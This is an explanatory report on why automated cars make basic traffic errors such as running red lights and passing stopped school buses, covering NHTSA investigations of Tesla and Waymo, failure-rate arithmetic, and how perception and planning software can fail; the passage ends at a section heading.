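# Basic errors in automated driving: why they persist, how their rate is estimated, and how to model the risk

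## What counts as a basic error, and what does it mean to fail at random?

The owner of a Tesla Model Y told the US road safety regulator that on 7 January 2026 the car stopped at a red left-turn light while using its Full Self-Driving software (vindecoder.site, *NHTSA ODI #11709468*, 2026). The owner said it then released its brake and accelerated into the intersection while the light was still red and cross traffic was flowing. The owner reported stamping on the brake before the car had fully entered.

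Nobody has independently verified that complaint, but it fits an investigation that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened into Teslas that ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025).

Automated driving is the use of sensors, computers and software to do some or all of the work of driving. It relies largely on machine learning (Richter, Puig Walz and colleagues, 2023, *Components and their failure rates in autonomous driving*). A training program adjusts the numbers in a neural network, which is a very large formula, step by step until its outputs match recorded examples. Engineers therefore don't write by hand the rules that turn a camera image into a braking command. Cars trained on very large amounts of driving handle most road situations, but occasionally one still does what the Model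 Y did.

A basic error is a breach of a simple, well-known driving rule that an attentive learner driver would obey. Two such rules are to stop at a red light and wait until it turns green, and to stop for a school bus that is letting children off. The comparison with a learner is only a test of whether the rule is basic, because a rule that is easy to state can still be hard for a camera and a computer to follow.

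An error counts as basic regardless of its outcome. In vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11664345* (2025), another unverified complaint, a Tesla owner described a car that waited about 45 seconds at a red light and then ran it when there was no cross traffic. Running the light was a basic error even though no harm resulted. An error also counts if it ends in a takeover, in which the human driver corrects the system or switches it off. The Model Y's software failed at that left turn even though its owner kept the car out of the cross traffic.

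Many of the best-known failures of driverless taxis happened in rare or hard situations. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a taxi that struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian and then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging the person underneath. Another taxi was following a bus with a pivot in the middle, tracked the front half and ran into the back half. A shortage of similar examples in training is at least a plausible explanation for these failures, but a much weaker one for running a red light.

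The boundary between basic errors and hard cases is not sharp. Koopman and Widen also describe a taxi that entered an intersection on green and collided with a fire truck crossing on red with its siren and lights on. This error is closer to the hard cases, because the driver has to let one signal override another at short notice, in a situation that most people meet only a few times a year. It could still be called basic, since yielding to emergency vehicles is in every learner's handbook.

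### Who is driving

How much a basic error matters, and who is supposed to catch it, depends on the level of automation. The usual scale has six levels and comes from SAE International's engineering standard *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The descriptions below follow NHTSA's plain-language version.

| Level | SAE's name | What the system does while engaged | What the human does |
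|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Gives warnings or intervenes for a moment in an emergency | Drives and watches the road |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers, or controls speed | Drives and watches the road |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Drives and watches the road |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Performs the whole driving task | Takes over when the system asks |
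| 4 | High driving automation | Performs the whole driving task within limited service areas | Rides as a passenger |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Performs the whole driving task on all roads and in all conditions | Rides as a passenger |

The most important division is between Levels 2 and 3. According to SAE's chart, reprinted in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public education campaign, up to Level 2 you are driving even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering, while from Level 3 upwards you are not driving even if you sit in the driver's seat. SAE reserves the term "driver assistance" for Level 1, but ordinary usage, including NHTSA's, extends it to Level 2, which is the kind of driver assistance that matters for basic errors. Systems at Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems. The levels describe who is responsible for the driving. They do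 not determine who pays after a crash, and NHTSA lists liability and insurance among the questions that policymakers have yet to settle.

Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system by Tesla's own classification. NHTSA states that the driver of a Level 2 system remains fully responsible at all times, including for obeying traffic laws. Tesla has also told courts and regulators that the driver must be ready to intervene, according to Ott (2026), in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*.

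Waymo's taxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, but only in certain areas, so they are Level 4. Few systems are at Level 3. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* names one Level 3 consumer system, Mercedes's Drive Pilot, which is authorised only on certain roads in California and Nevada.

A brand name does not reliably indicate a car's level of automation. Tesla markets a "Robotaxi" service in California, but its February 2026 regulatory filing, quoted in DSHR's Blog (2026), describes cars running Full Self-Driving (Supervised) with a licensed driver watching the road. Those cars belong at Level 2 with the privately owned Model Y, rather than with Waymo's cars.

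The sensible test for a basic error is whether the manoeuvre that the software commanded broke a traffic rule. A Level 2 system that runs a red light therefore makes a basic error, even though its design relies on the driver to stop it. One could argue that this reliance means the system has not failed, and Koopman and Widen report a similar defence from a manufacturer whose cars kept hitting stopped and crossing vehicles, but the argument does not help in counting basic errors. Whether a human should have caught the error, and whether they did, should be recorded separately.

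### Demands, rates and exposure

A *demand* is one occasion on which the system must act correctly. For red lights, the natural demand is one approach to a red light, and it lasts until the light turns green, so the Model Y failed the demand even though it stopped correctly. The *probability of failure on demand*, *p*, is the share of demands on which the system does the wrong thing. The *failure rate*, λ, is the expected number of failures per mile or per hour of driving. *Exposure* is the number of miles, hours or demands over which somebody counted the failures, and the count must be divided by it to give a frequency.

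If a car meets *d* red lights per mile, then

λ = *d* × *p*.

To use invented numbers, if a car approaches 0.5 red lights per mile and fails on one approach in a million, its failure rate is 0.5 × 0.000001 = 0.0000005 per mile, or one failure per 2 million miles. Multiplying by an average speed of 30 miles per hour gives 15 approaches an hour and one failure in about 67,000 hours. The failure rate per approach can also be calculated from the rate per mile. Ten failures in 20 million miles is one per 2 million miles, and dividing that rate by 0.5 red lights per mile gives one failure in a million approaches.

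Whether a failure rate of one in a million is small depends on how many red lights the cars meet. A car driven 12,000 miles a year meets 6,000 red lights and would be expected to run one about every 167 years. A million such cars would drive 12 billion miles a year and run about 6,000 red lights.

"One per 2 million miles" is an average, so failures won't be evenly spaced. If every approach has the same probability of failure *p*, and the result of one approach doesn't affect the next, the chance of at least one failure in *n* approaches is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over a million approaches, or 2 million miles, that chance is about 63 percent, so more than a third of cars would drive that far without a failure.

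A low failure rate per mile can also hide a high probability of failure per encounter. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that a car meets a stopped school bus once in 1,000 miles and illegally passes one such bus in 1,000. Its failure rate is then one per million miles, only twice the red-light rate above, although it is a thousand times more likely to fail at each bus than at each red light. Other errors, such as drifting across the centre line, can happen at any moment and have no obvious demand, so a rate per mile or per hour is the natural measure.

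Choosing the wrong demand can make an estimate wrong by orders of magnitude, because the software produces many outputs during a single approach to an obstacle. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) gives the example of an object detector that misses an obstacle in one camera frame. One miss may do no harm, since braking harder a moment later can make up for it, but repeated misses during the same approach may end in a collision.

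Richter and colleagues run into this difficulty. They take an experiment in which a combined laser and camera system detected pedestrians with 99.16 percent accuracy over 8,000 frames, or 267 seconds, and convert the accuracy *A* into a rate with the formula λ = −ln(*A*)/*t*. This gives 0.114 failures per hour, or about one every nine hours, which they present as an upper bound. The formula is correct if *A* is the probability of getting through the whole time *t* without a failure, but detection accuracy is ordinarily the share of individual judgements that are right. If 0.84 percent of the frames were wrong, there were about 67 wrong frames in those 267 seconds, or some 900 an hour, which is 8,000 times the published rate. Neither figure is the rate at which a car would fail to stop for a pedestrian, since that depends on how the wrong frames cluster.

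### Broken parts, faulty designs and inadequate functions

Safety engineers sort failures by cause because different causes call for different remedies. ISO 26262, the main standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, covers two sources of risk: random hardware failures and systematic failures (ISO, 2018).

A random hardware failure occurs unpredictably during a component's lifetime and follows a probability distribution, according to the standard quoted in *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021). *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of a light sensor that loses sensitivity. Engineers can't predict which sensor will fail next, but with data from enough sensors they can estimate how many will fail per million hours.

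Richter and colleagues describe the usual pattern of such failures over time, the bathtub curve. The failure rate λ starts high because of manufacturing flaws, levels out, and climbs again as parts wear out. On the flat stretch, most failures are random and λ is roughly constant, so all hours of operation can be counted equally. A second, independent sensor is a reasonable protection against these random failures.

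Systematic failures have a fixed cause, and removing them requires a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation. Firmware that crashes on a certain sequence of messages will crash on that sequence every time, in every car that runs it. A second copy of the firmware gives no protection, because it has the same fault.

Both categories concern departures from what the designers intended. Koopman and Widen point out that both rest on the assumption that a system is safe if it carries out its design intent perfectly. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers cases where that assumption is false. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality", which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from *functional insufficiencies*. These are cases where the function is inadequate even though nothing has broken.

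An insufficiency may be in the specification or in performance. As an example of the first, Koopman and Widen cite a recall of a driving system that its maker had programmed to roll through stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour, which is illegal. The car did what it was programmed to do, but the specification was wrong. An object detector that misses too many obstacles, even though its code has no defect, has an insufficiency in performance.

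A performance insufficiency can go unnoticed until a *triggering condition*, a particular combination of circumstances on the road, activates it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe the chain of events from there to an injury. The same chain applies to a traffic light detector that reads red arrows poorly when the sun is low behind them. The weakness is present on every drive. One evening the sun is low behind a red arrow (the triggering condition), the detector outputs "green" (the error), and the car sets off (the hazardous behaviour). Whether anyone gets hurt depends on the cross traffic and on whether somebody brakes.

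A failing camera or a bug in the code that matches traffic signals to lanes could also have sent the car into the same intersection, and a bystander could not tell which of the three was the cause.

A trained network doesn't fit neatly into the older categories of random and systematic failure. Nothing in it wears out like a sensor, but its errors seldom trace back to one design mistake that an engineer could find and correct. ISO 26262 treats software failures as systematic only, whereas *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* argues that a trained network also makes random errors.

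The white paper calls these failures random because machine-learned models are "stochastic by nature". Training does involve chance, but a finished network will normally give the same output whenever it receives exactly the same input. The variation comes from the input, since no two approaches to a traffic light produce quite the same images. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) concludes, more conservatively, that existing methods of failure analysis still apply, because a fault in a trained component can only raise its error rate, meaning wrong outputs for some inputs, and most failures of ordinary software take that form too. That seems right about the form of the failure, but it provides no way to know beforehand which inputs will produce the wrong output.

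A failure of a trained driving system is random if nobody can predict when it will happen, so that a probability is the best available description. The cause may still be entirely deterministic. A rate of one failure in a million approaches could mean that every approach carries the same tiny chance of failure. It could also mean that the car fails every time it meets one combination of signal, sunlight and road layout, which happens once in a million approaches. Deciding which of these the recorded failures resemble takes evidence. The expected number of failures across a large fleet is the same either way, but in the second case a commuter who turns left at that light every evening faces a higher risk because they meet the combination more often.

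## Which basic errors have automated cars made on public roads?

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation (PE25012) of Teslas that ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes. It covers every Tesla that has had Full Self-Driving, an estimated 2,882,566 cars. NHTSA started with 58 reports, of which 44 were complaints from the public and 14 were crash reports or media stories. Fourteen of the 58 described a crash and ten described an injury. In all, 23 people were hurt and nobody died.

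The crash reports are stronger evidence than the complaints. A complaint is one person's account, and NHTSA counts it before anyone has verified it. The crash reports come from Tesla itself, because NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes that involve driver assistance or automated driving. When Tesla files one, it tells the regulator that its software was in use at or shortly before the crash, but it doesn't necessarily accept that the software caused the crash.

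NHTSA describes three main types of error.

| Type of error | Complaints | Media reports | Crash reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lights | 18 | 1 | 6 |
| Entering opposing lanes, or trying to enter a road the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight on from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 1 | 4 |

The categories in the table overlap because, according to NHTSA, some complaints alleged more than one type of error, so it is a coincidence that the numbers add up to 58. The table has 12 crash reports, for example, while NHTSA's file lists only 11. The table includes at most 42 of the 44 complaints, so at least two must describe something else.

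Some of the 18 red-light complaints may not describe a car that ran a light, because NHTSA also counted cars that failed to detect and display the right signal on the screen. But in each of the six crash reports, a Tesla drove into an intersection against a red light and then collided with other vehicles. Four of those crashes caused injuries. At least some of the cars appear to have stopped completely before entering the intersection. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland.

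NHTSA wants to know whether the software sometimes acts so unexpectedly that even an attentive driver can't supervise it. In some of the reports, the car seems to have moved into an opposing lane, giving the driver little warning or chance to intervene.

By 3 December 2025 the count had grown to 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports, according to an information request that NHTSA (2025) sent to Tesla. News of the investigation may have prompted some of the new complaints, so the increase is weak evidence that the errors had become more common. In the same letter, NHTSA also included violations at railway crossings in the alleged defect.

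NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline of every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Each timeline was to include how the software had classified the signals and lane markings, whether it had classified them correctly, and whether its classifications conflicted with the map. Tesla also had to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened. The timelines would distinguish cars that misidentified a red light from cars that identified it correctly but ran it, a difference that doesn't show up in counts of reports.

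NHTSA later gave Tesla more time to reply, as Ott reported in 2026. No subsequent closure, upgrade or recall is known. In December 2026, PE25012 was therefore probably still a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage of an investigation, though this is unconfirmed.

A separate NHTSA investigation covers how the same software handles poor visibility in 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. In nine incidents, one of which killed a pedestrian, the software failed to recognise in time that something like sun glare, fog or dust had impaired its cameras. NHTSA has upgraded this investigation to an engineering analysis, which often comes just before a recall. The upgrade and the nine incidents are not part of PE25012, which is at an earlier stage and concerns whether the software obeys signals, signs and lane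 markings.

### The stop-sign crash in Buena Vista

On the evening of 6 July 2025, a Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, and hit a Honda Civic that was turning left. The crash killed the Civic's driver, 82-year-old Stephen Field, and injured the Tesla's driver and three passengers.

The account so far comes from the state police. Local reports didn't mention driver assistance. In *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, Lambert (2026) matched the crash to a report Tesla had filed with NHTSA, which listed the driver assistance status as "Verified Engaged". Lambert's outlet, Electrek, made the match, and neither the police nor NHTSA has announced it. If the match is correct, Tesla itself has reported that driver assistance was on.

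Tesla redacted parts of the report, so the public doesn't know which feature was on. Full Self-Driving is supposed to stop at stop signs, whereas Tesla's basic Autopilot steers and controls speed but leaves stop signs to the driver. Driving through the sign broke a basic rule either way, but if Autopilot was on, the software was not built to obey that rule.

NHTSA recorded no deaths when it opened PE25012 three months later, so this crash was evidently not among the 58 reports.

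### Waymo and the school buses

The best-documented basic errors by driverless cars are Waymo's failures to stay stopped for school buses. While children get on or off, the bus flashes red lights and swings out a hinged stop sign, called a stop arm, and other drivers must stay stopped.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. The taxi stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and continued along the bus's left side, past the stop arm. NHTSA (2025) learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation, PE25013, on 17 October. Waymo's taxis were driving about 2 million miles a week, and NHTSA considered it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

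Waymo's automated taxis have driven past stopped school buses. Atlanta's public schools reported six cases between May and 11 November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras, counted 19 in the school year that began in August. In one of these, a taxi stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was still crossing the street.

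Waymo explained the fault in a recall notice filed on 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is designed to keep taxis from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In mid-September Waymo widely deployed a release that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a taxi waiting for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the taxi moved off to clear the path. These taxis had already stopped or were stopping for the bus, so a failure to detect it doesn't explain why they moved off.

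Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in the number of taxis passing school buses. The company decided on 30 October to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule and installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which received the new software without a workshop visit before Waymo filed the notice. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November, and reported no collisions.

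This explanation can't account for every case the schools recorded. Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with a release dated 20 August, but Atlanta's count goes back to May, so at least its earliest cases must have had another cause. The November update also changed other things about how the taxis behave around school buses, and Waymo didn't say why.

When Waymo announced the recall, it said it believed the fix was sufficient and declined to suspend service around schools, as Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Austin district already doubted the fix. In a letter quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district said that five of its 19 incidents happened after Waymo had assured it on 5 November that the problem was under control. Those five are weak evidence against the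 fix, because some taxis didn't receive it until 17 November.

Waymo taxis continued to pass school buses illegally in Austin after a software update. On 19 December, one appeared to slow down without fully stopping as an adult and a child crossed in front of it to reach a school bus, bringing the school district's count to at least 22 incidents (The Independent, *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*). Children were visible in seven of the videos. By late January 2026, the district had counted 23 incidents and Atlanta's had counted nine (Blad, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, 2026). CBS News reported at least two dozen in Austin, at least four of them since the update (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in*).

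The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a federal agency that investigates accidents and makes recommendations but can't enforce them. Its preliminary account of one Austin case, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), is the most detailed description of any of these errors. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi met a school bus that was loading students on the other side of an undivided road. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

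The taxi was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The taxi's software sent a query to a remote assistant, a person who advises driverless cars from a distance, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. Another car went by. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind the taxi followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers.

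The error was partly human, because the assistant's answer was wrong. It still counts as a basic error by the automated service, because Waymo relies on such answers and the taxi broke the rule. Its immediate cause also differed from the one in the recall notice, so correcting the priority between two rules would not have prevented it.

Ten months later, on 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the recall had fixed the defect, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported the fix complete in November 2025. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

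NHTSA marked its total count of incidents as confidential and listed only eight citations from the Austin district, according to a blog post about the filing, Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The counts that Austin and Atlanta had published by January 2026 suggest that most incidents came before the fix, whereas most of those NHTSA counted came after it. NHTSA presumably knows of later incidents, or incidents in other places, that nobody has made public.

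Most of the incidents happened after the fix, but the fix may still have helped. The repair was finished only about two months after the faulty software's wide release, and nearly a year then passed before the query. NHTSA was also looking for cases by then. But the errors clearly continued, and NHTSA has not yet said why.

Waymo's statement about citations is also hard to weigh, because a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and issues a ticket. Waymo's own monitoring found the first incident that the company traced to the recalled software, which happened on 22 September 2025 and led to no citation.

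### Red lights and other errors by driverless taxis

On 14 December 2016, the day Uber began offering rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco, a dashboard camera filmed one of the cars running a red light. The car had a human safety driver, and Uber blamed human error. But in February 2017 The New York Times reported that the car had been driving itself, citing internal Uber documents and two unnamed employees. According to the documents, Uber's mapping software had failed to recognise six traffic lights in the San Francisco area.

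In a more recent case, FOX 4's *Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection* describes a viewer's dashboard video of a driverless Waymo taxi. The taxi creeps forward on Irving Boulevard, then enters the intersection on red and drives through moving traffic. Nobody was hurt. Waymo told the station that the light was "heavily dimmed" when seen from the right-turn lane and that it was working on the problem. No regulator has published a finding, but the case is reasonably secure because there is a video and Waymo offered an explanation rather than a denial. A single incident doesn't show how often Waymo's taxis run red lights.

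Dimming may make this case harder than an ordinary red light, but a learner who couldn't tell what a signal was showing would still be expected to wait, or at least not to drive into cross traffic.

Police officers have witnessed other errors. In autumn 2025, a Waymo taxi made an illegal U-turn at a traffic light in front of police in San Bruno, California. They could not ticket it because state law allowed citations only to a human driver. The Los Angeles Times article *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) reports that from 1 July 2026 officers can instead send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles then reviews. Police in Austin told FOX 4 that robotaxis had failed to follow officers' hand signals and had driven around barricades into closed construction zones.

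Waymo has also recalled its software over construction zones. It restricted freeway driving while it developed a remedy, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall. Errors in construction zones are borderline between basic errors and hard cases, because any learner knows not to drive around a barricade, but temporary cones and lane markings can confuse experienced drivers.

There is much less evidence against Tesla's robotaxis. On 23 September 2026 NHTSA received a petition alleging that they exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petition covers about 1,000 Model Ys and Cybercabs of the 2026 model year with an automated driving system engaged, not the supervised Level 2 cars that Tesla runs in California. The petitioner supplied links to three videos. NHTSA had no reports of crashes or injuries when it opened a file on 9 October to decide whether to grant or deny the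 petition (NHTSA, 2026).

A Waymo taxi hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, but the crash is not yet evidence of a basic error. The child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. Waymo says the taxi braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. NHTSA is examining, among other things, whether the taxi kept to the speed limit. If it was speeding, the case would count as a basic error.

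### What the cases have in common

Many of these cars stopped or began to stop, as they should have, but then failed to stay stopped. The Waymo taxis in the recall had stopped or were stopping for the bus, some of the Teslas that crashed at red lights had apparently come to a complete halt, and so had the Model Y in the complaint of January 2026. While a car waits 45 seconds at a light, its software has to decide repeatedly whether to go, and one wrong decision is enough to send it through the red light. The Buena Vista crash is an exception, since the police say the Tesla failed to stop at all.

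Few of the errors involved unusual conditions. The bus in Austin was loading students in daylight and clear weather, and five human drivers made the same mistake within moments of the taxi. Turn-only lanes and double yellow lines are common on American roads. The dimmed signal in Dallas is the clearest exception.

Most of these cases became known because someone outside the company recorded or reported them. Cameras on Austin's buses and a driver's dashboard camera in Dallas recorded some, and Tesla owners reported errors they experienced in their own cars. The exceptions are Tesla's crash reports and the event that Waymo detected through its own monitoring. If an automated taxi went straight from a turn-only lane on an empty street, with no passenger and no collision, there would probably be no public record of it.

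## How does a car decide to stop at a red light, and where can that fail?

Stopping at a red light takes several steps, including recognising the colour of the lamp. In the traditional *modular* design, a separate program does each step and passes its result to the next. In an *end-to-end* design, one trained network turns camera images directly into a path for the car to follow. Either kind of car can run a red light, but the cause is easier to find in a modular one because engineers can check each program's output.

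### One approach through a modular system

A car is approaching an intersection at 30 miles per hour and needs to turn left. A red arrow controls its lane, and a round green light controls the lane to its right. Manufacturers divide the work differently, but the software has to complete roughly the following steps.

Many systems begin with a detailed map that stores the position of each signal. The software uses this map and the car's position and heading to calculate where the lamps should appear in the camera image. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (2025) describes this as a common way to pick out the lights that apply to the car. The method fails if the map is out of date, for example after a road crew puts up a temporary signal. Uber's mapping software reportedly went wrong at this step in San Francisco. Small errors in the car's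 heading also matter, since an error of one degree shifts the expected position of a lamp 60 metres away by about a metre.

The next program searches the image for signals and outputs a box around each one. It can miss a signal when a truck hides the lamp, the sun shines straight into the lens, or the lamp is so far away that it covers only a few pixels. Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, add that a camera on the road may be misaligned, or calibrated differently from the one that recorded the training images.

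A missed traffic light is dangerous because the detector's output is the same as at an intersection with no lights. Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Perception, All Maneuvers*, built a test of traffic-light understanding in which a direction with no identifiable signal counts as "go". This rule is sensible for a right turn that no light controls, but a car that applied it after missing a red light would drive on. A map gives some protection, because if it contains a signal that the detector can't find, the software can slow the car down instead of treating the intersection as uncontrolled.

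Once the software has a box around the lamp, it classifies the lamp's colour and shape. It takes the small patch of pixels in the box and outputs a label such as "red, left arrow", usually with a probability. Low sun can wash out the colour, and at a distance an arrow can blur into a disc. A dim lamp can also look unlit, and Waymo attributed the Dallas case to a heavily dimmed signal.

In the example, the software has correctly identified a red arrow and a green disc, and must now work out which one applies to the car. It combines the list of lights with the lane layout and the planned route. One rule of thumb is to pick the largest and highest light in the image, but *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving* reports that such assumptions often fail at complex intersections. Other methods, surveyed in *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026), use the arrows painted on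 the road or match the lights to a laser scan of the scene. Painted arrows wear away, and queuing cars cover them. If the software matches the green disc to the left-turn lane, the car will run the red arrow even though the software identified every colour correctly.

The camera delivers many images a second, so the software combines them before acting. One of the systems in the survey does this with a hidden Markov model, which keeps a running probability for each colour and updates it with every image, taking into account how signals normally change. The model therefore treats a single green image in a long run of red ones as more likely to be a misreading than a real change. This filtering also delays the car's response. If the filter takes half a second to register that a light has turned red, a car at 30 miles per hour travels almost 7 metres in that time.

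The planning program takes the filtered colour of the light, the position of the stop line, the car's speed and the surrounding traffic, and outputs a speed for each moment ahead. A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, which is about 30 metres at 30 miles per hour with firm braking of 3 metres per second squared. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes the decision as a switch between two policies. Under the cautious policy, the car slows enough to stop if the light turns red. Under the other, it commits to crossing, and must enter before its own light turns red and leave before the cross street gets green. A misplaced stop line or a late switch can put the car in the intersection on red. A conflict between goals can do the same, as with the Waymo taxis that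 moved off to avoid blocking a school bus.

After stopping, the car has to stay stopped, even if it is so close to the signal that the lamp is above the camera's view. The lane to the right may get a green light, and the car in it may start to move. A hand-written rule can ignore that car, but a trained component may have learned to treat its movement as a sign of green, because the two often occur together in recorded driving.

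### Ten frames can be no better than one

Suppose the software misreads a red light as green in 1 percent of frames and uses ten frames to decide. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 100 billion billion. The chance that six or more are wrong, enough to swing a majority vote, is about one in 5 billion.

Now suppose glare spoils every frame on 1 percent of approaches and none on the others. The software still misreads 1 percent of all frames, so a test that scores frames one at a time would give the same result as before. But all ten frames are wrong on one approach in a hundred, so checking ten frames is no better than checking one.

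Real errors are probably a mixture. If glare spoils every frame on a share *g* of approaches, and on the rest the software misreads each frame independently with probability *q*, then the chance that all *n* frames are wrong is

*P* = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *q*ⁿ.

With *g* at 0.1 percent and *q* at 0.9 percent, the software again misreads about 1 percent of frames, and only a tenth of those errors come from glare. But over ten frames, the second term is nearly zero and *P* is 0.1 percent, almost all of it due to glare. Adding more frames can't bring *P* below *g*.

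A dirty lens, a hidden lamp, an outdated map or a wrong lane match can also last for the whole approach. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore suggest describing a dangerous pattern of errors by, for example, the total time a detector misses an obstacle during an approach, whether in one stretch or several. The car's radar and laser scanners are little help with a lamp's colour because they mainly measure distance and movement.

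The same arithmetic applies to a car that is waiting. At ten frames a second, a 45-second wait produces 450 frames. If each frame had an independent 1 percent chance of being misread as green, the software would output at least one false green on 99 percent of such waits, so it can't act on single frames. Requiring five green frames in a row before the car moves would cut false starts to roughly one in 20 million waits. But if the software matched another lane's green light to the car's lane, the error would repeat from frame to frame and pass that check in half a second.

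### From camera image to path in one network

Engineers commonly train an end-to-end network to imitate the paths an expert driver took. This training doesn't require the network to produce an output labelled "red". Any information it extracts about the lamp may be spread over thousands of internal numbers, along with information about lanes and other cars, and affects the path only as much as training has made it. The network still has to distinguish the red arrow from the green disc beside it, but engineers can't inspect that step separately.

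Li and colleagues say that end-to-end systems cost less to develop and have fewer faults from fitting separate modules together. They tested four of these systems in simulated situations that a safe driver could have handled, as they had earlier done with four modular systems. Both groups broke traffic rules, so neither design seems to eliminate such errors.

End-to-end networks can overlook traffic lights because the lights are small. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, argue that vehicles and the shape of the road dominate a network's internal picture of the scene, at the expense of lights and signs. When they first added lights and signs to one network's training as another category of object, its overall driving score on the NAVSIM-v2 benchmark fell from 25.1 to 24.3. With a separate output for lights and signs,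 the score rose to 26.1. Further changes, including one that kept the network from averaging away features only a few pixels wide, brought it to 28.9.

An end-to-end car can still show the traffic light on a screen, because engineers can add an extra output for it. *RedLight-VLA* (Sai Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) adds a similar small output, which reports whether a traffic light applies to the car and whether it is red or green. The network takes half a second of front-camera video, along with the car's recent motion and its route, and predicts a path for the next five seconds. The colour it reported matched the labels from a separate perception system 93.7 percent of the time.

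But they caution that this agreement doesn't show that the path depends on the reported colour. A different part of the network generates the path. It has access to the same internal numbers, but may give them little weight compared with, say, the movement of a neighbouring car that is setting off. If a car's display uses an extra output of this kind, it can correctly show red while the path leads through the intersection.

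Making "red" an explicit output changed the predicted paths only slightly. Sai Sudhakar and colleagues compared the paths with recorded drives in which the real driver had stayed behind the stop line. The predicted path crossed the line in 7.3 percent of these cases without the extra output and 6.8 percent with it. Unnecessary stops at green lights rose from 3.2 to 4.0 percent, or to 3.9 percent when training also put more weight on braking and setting off. These figures have no error margins, so the improvement at red lights may be partly due to chance.

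Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that such outputs can matter. When they trained the network to locate lights and signs without identifying their type or the colour they showed, it scored 26.2 instead of 28.9. The path apparently depended at least partly on what the signals meant, although the score covers all aspects of driving, not just red lights.

A modular car can also drive through a red light that it displays correctly, because the screen may show the red arrow while the planner follows the green disc. This is presumably why NHTSA asked Tesla for crash timelines that cover what the software showed the driver, what movement it planned and how it indicated that plan, as well as the signals it perceived. NHTSA also asked for the version of the map data for the location of every incident.

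Engineers can combine the two designs by adding a hand-written check that blocks any path through a red light. Sai Sudhakar and colleagues cite InterFuser, a system that feeds a traffic-light output to a rule-based safety controller. The check still depends on matching the right light to the car's lane, so a wrong match can make it fail too.

### Measured error rates

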